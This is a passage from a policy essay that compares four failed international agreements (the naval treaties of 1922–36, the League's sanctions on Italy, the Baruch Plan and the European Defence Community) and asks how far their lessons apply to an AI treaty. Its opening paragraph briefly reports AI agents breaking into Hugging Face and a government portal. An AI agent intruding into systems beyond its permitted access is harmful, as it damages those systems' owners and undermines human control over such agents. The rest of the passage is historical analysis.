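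Since the paper appeared in March 2026, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. These incidents helped produce the Call for Control, but no binding treaty followed. Perhaps the incidents did too little damage to change anyone's mind, or perhaps governments had no draft ready to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues would expect either of these to prevent a treaty, so 2026 is only a weak test of their argument.

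Some crises aren't survivable even with preparation. An engineered pathogen might kill millions of people before diplomats met, and MIRI's members would say that superintelligence could kill everyone before a treaty was signed. Controls on laboratories and on the most dangerous releases therefore need to be in place before a disaster, even if only a few countries adopt them at first.

Rules made in a crisis also raise problems of consent. Wilkinson and colleagues say weakened vetoes help make fast action possible, but a veto may be the only say a small country has. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN expanded a list of suspected supporters of terrorism whose money every member had to freeze. Those listed could not see the evidence or put their case to a court. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European order freezing the funds of one listed man, the Saudi businessman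 Yassin Kadi, because he had been unable to defend himself. The unfair procedure had made it harder to enforce a rule that bound every state.

Governments can deal with much of this in advance. A draft agreement could name the institutes that would confirm an emergency, the measures they could order and the countries they would have to inform. The emergency powers could end after 90 days unless separate majorities of producer and dependent states renewed them. Kenya could raise any objections while the text was still a draft and the other governments had time to consider them.

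## Four agreements that failed, and what caused each failure

A small country can have a say in an agreement and still get no protection from it. Ethiopia belonged to the League of Nations, whose members had promised to act together against aggressors, but when Italy invaded it in 1935, the League's response failed. The naval treaties of the same period, a plan to put atomic energy under international control and a treaty for a joint European army also failed. The four failed for different reasons, and only some of those reasons apply to AI.

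### The naval treaties, 1922–36

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were enlarging their fleets at great expense. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by specifying which ships each country should scrap. Three months later the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (U.S. State Department, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3.

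Britain avoided a building race against a richer country, and President Harding got the savings that Congress was demanding. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, as The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. He accepted the lower limit in return for a freeze on bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam. An American fleet attacking Japan would then have to cross the ocean without new forward bases to resupply it.

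The treaty worked well for about five years. Roger Dingman, in a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, records that governments scrapped ships exactly as it directed and cut their naval budgets. The ships were so easy to see that governments needed no inspectors, but they had to tell one another when they began building a replacement and how large it would be.

Countries then competed in building the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. They could build as many cruisers as they liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches, and admirals soon wanted cruisers of exactly the maximum size. A 1927 conference in Geneva tried to limit cruisers and failed. Britain insisted on keeping more than anyone else, an American admiral threatened Japan with an arms race, and no head of government put much effort into rescuing the talks.

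The Depression made governments keener to save money, and they met again in London in 1930. This time the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. The table combines the Washington figures with those in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Type of ship (year of limit) | United States, tons | Japan, tons | Japan's share of the American limit |
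|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four types of ship added in 1930, Japan was allowed 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage, just below the 70 per cent its naval staff had demanded. Its share was much lower for heavy cruisers, which admirals in both countries thought essential for winning a battle. To soften this limit, the United States agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935.

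The compromise satisfied the diplomats but split the Japanese government. The navy's chief of staff, Katō Kanji, fought the treaty, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of his wounds. Over the next few years Katō's faction forced the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. The economic case for the treaties also weakened, because governments that had cut warships to save money in the 1920s found in the 1930s that building them helped revive the economy. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that his government wanted to abolish the ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice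 jointly, but none had agreed.

Japan proposed a "common upper limit" for every navy. Davis, the chief American delegate, replied in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal navies would not make countries equally safe. If the United States had five units of naval strength and had to keep two in the Atlantic, it could send three to the Pacific, matching Japan's three. If Japan also had five, it would outnumber the Americans there by five to three. The arithmetic is reasonable, but Japan would have had to accept a permanently smaller navy on the advice of the country whose navy it most feared.

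The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of the year. Japan had a legal right to leave, and Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. Japan's departure did more damage than it needed to because, under one clause, notice from any single member ended the Washington treaty for all five.

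Historians disagree about whether the treaties did any good. The American admiral and historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought they had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Japanese writers after the war tended to conclude that their country had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the military. More recent work, which Dingman summarises, suggests that the limits pushed American officers to improve their aircraft carriers and submarines.

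The cause of the breakdown is also in dispute. Hall, in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), stresses that the system left out some countries and some technologies. Costlow, in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (NIPP, 2022), argues that arms control only confirms political decisions governments have already made. That argument fits 1922 better than 1930, when Hamaguchi had to overcome his own navy to get a treaty. Dingman also partly blames Britain and the United States, whose leaders no longer thought the limits essential and did little to save them.

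### The League of Nations and Abyssinia, 1935–36

Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises committed an act of war against all the others. The other members promised to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The agreement offered Ethiopia far more protection than it could provide for itself. Britain and France stood to gain a deterrent that they might later need against Germany.

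Italy gave plenty of warning before it invaded Ethiopia. It assembled nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 support staff in its colonies bordering the country, according to an account on the history site Bunk. Their supplies came through the Suez Canal. Closing the canal might have stopped the invasion, but it might also have started a war between Italy and Britain.

Italy attacked Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Eight days later, League members voted fifty to one that Italy had broken the Covenant, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. Albania, Austria and Hungary, which depended on Italy or sympathised with its fascist government, abstained. From 18 November members restricted arms sales, loans and other trade with Italy, but they went on selling it oil, coal and iron.

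Oil was the most serious omission. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006) uses an Italian industrial census to estimate the effects of wider sanctions. Italian industry would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany, which had left the League, kept supplying it. Italy was vulnerable to an oil embargo, but the United States was the world's largest producer and had never joined the League. An earlier version of the study, *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, concludes that the result would have depended entirely on what the American government counted as "normal" peacetime supply.

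Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italy needs 100 barrels of oil a week and gets 80 from League members and 20 from the United States. If the members stop selling and American companies continue at 20, Italy loses four-fifths of its oil. But if those companies increase their sales to 70, Italy loses less than a third, and League members have handed most of their business to competitors. A staged release of an AI model has the same weakness when a capable developer stays outside the agreement.

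The League was also slow. According to official papers in the Internet Archive, it appointed a committee of experts on 22 January 1936, nearly 16 weeks after the invasion. While the experts examined whether an oil embargo would work, the Italian army continued to advance. The US Senate refused to give President Roosevelt the authority to stop oil sales, Bunk reports.

Britain and France also hesitated because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. In December 1935 their foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy large parts of Ethiopia. Newspapers revealed the plan, and Hoare resigned. Italian forces entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* notes that Mussolini had used the sanctions to rally Italians behind the war. Italy left the League in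 1937 and allied with Germany anyway.

Most historians have condemned Britain for failing to lead. *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936* (Smith) uses British government papers opened in 1967 to argue that Britain did lead, although reluctantly, and that the League would probably have imposed no sanctions without it. *Sanctions and Security* (Baer, 2009) adds that members thought at the time that limited sanctions had a fair chance of success. They may have been sincere, but most had much less at stake than Ethiopia, which could lose its independence. They were risking some trade to protect a country that few of their citizens had visited.

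### The Baruch Plan, 1946

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised their government in September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, that its lead would last no more than three or four years. They thought that only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. Their ideas shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

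The report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of atomic production. This would make inspection easier because any such plant in national hands would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was really for peaceful purposes.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. He added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarmament before controls. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted a ban on producing and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones.

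Both countries stood to gain from a deal, which would have ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs and kept the Soviet Union from building its own. But each wanted the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its laboratories and uranium plants while the United States still had bombs that could destroy them. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building their own.

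Negotiators can often deal with this by dividing a bargain into small steps. If two countries with equal forces take turns giving up a tenth of their weapons, neither ever falls more than a tenth behind. Dividing the bargain was much harder in 1946 because the United States had only a handful of bombs, a single hidden one could destroy a city, and the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its plants secret again once it had revealed them.

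The two sides also argued about the veto that each of the five permanent members holds in the Security Council. American officials saw little value in a treaty whose violators could veto their own punishment. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection there. A later version of the terms, in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, denied governments a veto over inspections as well as punishment.

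TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported at the time that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Their criticism was reasonable, because punishing a great power would probably have meant fighting it, whatever the voting rules. Baruch's demand therefore added little security, and it was certain to offend Moscow. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reports that the proposed terms already recognised that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence.

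The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied, and the talks dragged on without result. By then the United States had tested two more bombs in the Pacific and passed the McMahon Act. Soviet scientists had continued their own programme, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

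Each side blamed the other's priorities. The Soviet delegation told the United Nations Security Council that the Commission's task had been to prohibit atomic weapons as part of a general reduction in arms. An opposing delegate told the General Assembly that the Soviet proposal had no effective way to enforce such a ban.

Some historians think that Baruch ruined a promising plan by demanding that no country be able to veto punishment, while others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that stopped him from getting a bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* partly support the doubters. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. That doesn't establish how they would have answered a better offer.

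### The European Defence Community, 1952–54

The Korean War, which began in 1950, persuaded the United States that Western Europe needed West German soldiers to defend it against the Soviet Union. Many French people were appalled, since German troops had occupied their country only six years earlier. Prime Minister René Pleven proposed a compromise in which West Germans would serve in a European army and West Germany would have no army of its own.

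France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for this European Defence Community (EDC) on 27 May 1952. West Germany would regain most of its sovereignty and contribute soldiers to a joint army, so its neighbours would benefit from German troops without having to trust a German general staff. France could keep separate forces for Indochina and Africa, according to the ALCIDE Project's *The European Defense Community*. Britain and the United States declared their support but did not join, and Winston Churchill called the joint army a "sludgy amalgam".

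By 1954 the danger that had prompted the treaty seemed smaller, because Stalin had died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July. Mourlon-Druol, a historian at the European University Institute, gives this as the first of three reasons for the French rejection. Other objections had not weakened. The Gaullists would not give up a national army, the Communists opposed an alliance against Moscow, and a federation of deportees and Resistance fighters produced a poster warning of a return to Nazi atrocities.

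Four of the six countries had already approved the EDC treaty, and Italy was ready to. The new French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, had doubts and asked the other governments to make the joint army less supranational, but they refused. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* explains that he then declined to stake his government's survival on the vote.

On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate and killed the treaty. Papers Past's *Final Vote* reported that Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister, had told the deputies that the EDC would mean the end of France. TIME's *The Assassination* reported that neither Pleven nor Robert Schuman, who had signed the treaty for France, got a chance to speak.

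Supporters of the treaty blamed Mendès France, whose cabinet had abstained. Cliffipedia's *Treaty establishing the European Defence Community* lists 31 abstentions. If all 31 deputies had opposed the motion, it would still have passed 319 to 295, so the cabinet's abstention did not decide the result. Mendès France might have changed more votes by threatening to resign, but nobody can know how many. The same page cites a 2024 article by Federico Fabbrini of Dublin City University, who found that France and Italy could still legally ratify the treaty and bring it into force.

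Western governments agreed on a substitute within two months. West Germany would join NATO with its own army, which France had designed the EDC to prevent, but that army would serve under NATO command, and West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Britain promised to keep troops on the Continent, which reassured the French. The National Assembly narrowly accepted these terms in December 1954, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. France got the German soldiers it needed without having to merge its own army.

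### Comparing the causes

| Agreement | Shifting power | Unequal stakes | Sequence and trust | Domestic consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Important: a more ambitious Japan demanded parity | The United States and Britain had more than one ocean to defend | Minor, because large ships were easy to count | Probably decisive: opponents took over Japan's navy |
| League and Abyssinia | Germany's rise made Italy a more valuable ally | Decisive: only Ethiopia risked its survival | Members feared losing oil sales to the United States | The US Senate would not authorise an oil embargo |
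| Baruch Plan | Both sides expected the American lead to end | Only one country had the bomb | Decisive: neither side would go first | Congress was unlikely to give up the bombs without inspection |
| European Defence Community | The Soviet threat seemed to fade | France would give up an army and West Germany would regain soldiers | Many French people still feared Germany | Decisive: the National Assembly stopped the treaty |

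The causes often made each other worse. Japanese admirals could use the unequal ratios to attack the politicians who had accepted them, which weakened support for the treaty in Japan. In France, opposition to a joint army mattered more once the Soviet threat seemed less urgent. The treaty might have survived if the Assembly had voted in the summer of 1952, during the Korean War, but governments let 27 months pass between signature and vote.

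### How far the comparison with AI holds

Private companies make frontier models, whereas states owned the warships and the atomic bombs. Private ownership hurts an agreement because a government has to control its own developers before it can keep a promise to another government. It can also help, since companies want foreign customers and can give defenders access without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The difference is limited, because private companies also sold much of the oil that Italy's army used. Even if the League had dealt only with governments, it would still have needed Washington to restrain American oil companies.

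Software is much easier to copy than a battleship. The Washington treaty required a navy scrapping a ship to remove its guns and ammunition within six months of the treaty taking effect, and to sink it or break it up within 18. A developer that deletes a model can't prove that nobody kept a copy. The Acheson–Lilienthal idea of owning the raw material also works less well for AI, because controlling chips does not remove models that people have already downloaded. Easy copying therefore greatly weakens agreements that limit weapons, but it helps agreements to share defences, because fixes spread just as easily.

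AI capabilities also change much faster than warships did. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on new technology eight years after it took effect, and members had to give two years' notice before leaving. If open-weight models keep matching closed ones on cyber tests within four to seven months, they could catch up with successive frontiers three to six times during a two-year notice period.

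Early warning is also harder with AI. Naval treaty members had to report when they started work on a new ship, which took years to finish. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests a similar rule, under which companies would notify their government before training a frontier model. He says training the most capable systems takes months, so a foreign government that received this notice would have far less time to respond than naval treaty members had.

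One clause of the 1930 treaty would suit AI better. A member threatened by new ships from a country outside the limits could exceed its own limit after telling the other members why, and they could then increase theirs proportionately. A similar rule could end a staged release early once an outside developer has caught up, but it would need a clear trigger. The naval clause left each country to judge its own security needs, and in 1936 Japan used it, with American consent, to keep more submarines than its limit allowed during the treaty's last weeks, U.S. State Department records show.

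The 1922 naval treaty fixed each country's rank for as long as it lasted, which Japanese officers found humiliating. AI is changing rapidly, and a developer that is behind this year may lead the next. This may give states less reason to fight over their current ranking, unless a treaty makes it permanent. To avoid repeating the mistake of 1922, they should not write today's American lead into the text.

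Defenders can share repairs without sharing the model that found the flaws, and this is the most helpful difference from the situation in 1946. Negotiators then could not separate peaceful atomic technology from bombs as easily, because the same plants could supply both. There are also thousands of small repairs to share, so rivals can exchange a few and see what happens before they exchange more, which avoids much of the argument about who goes first.

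Somebody still has to install shared repairs, and rich countries may be no more willing to pay for that work in poor countries than League members were to give up oil sales. Repairs also don't restrain a government that wants to use a model for attack. Agreements to limit AI resemble the naval treaties and the Baruch Plan more closely than agreements to share repairs do, and the record of those earlier efforts is less encouraging.

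The EDC also suggests that an alliance can lose support when people feel safer. MIRI, which uses wartime alliances as a model for an agreement to halt superintelligence, accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A successful defence can therefore undermine its own funding, because a year without a serious AI attack makes the next year's budget harder to justify. Governments could commit several years of funding while the danger is still in the news. In case a parliament rejects a plan to train models jointly, they could also prepare a looser alternative, as NATO turned out to be to the EDC in 1954.

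### Why four failures give no odds of success

This section covers only agreements that failed, so readers can't use its four cases to estimate how likely an AI agreement is to fail.

These four failures can't show that the causes in the table are more common in agreements that fail than in those that succeed. In an invented example, 20 of 100 agreements fail, and domestic opposition is strong in 15 of the 20 failures and 60 of the 80 successes. The share is 75 per cent in both groups, so knowing about the opposition would not help anyone predict the result. The Montreal Protocol succeeded although its members also had unequal stakes, which governments dealt with by paying poorer members.

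Different failures would also suggest different lessons. None of these four agreements collapsed mainly because a member cheated in secret, so including the Biological Weapons Convention would make inspection seem much more important. If COVAX were included, the main problem might seem to be rich members making their own arrangements.

The word "failed" fits some of these agreements better than others. The EDC never started, but the Washington treaty was in force for more than 13 years and stopped several navies from building far more battleships. An AI agreement that lasted that long would still be in force after dozens of frontier models had been replaced. Its members might reasonably call it a success even if it then ended in the same way.

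People also tend to choose the history that suits their argument. Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that critics of nuclear arms control have relied heavily on the naval treaties, which they blame for leaving the United States unprepared for the Second World War. Dingman describes Cold War theorists who studied the same treaties and reached contradictory conclusions about whether arms control could work without first settling political disputes. A fairer test would list every agreement of a certain kind before examining how each one ended. Until then, the four cases are more useful to a negotiator as a source of questions, such as which important supplier is outside the agreement and which parliament has yet to vote.
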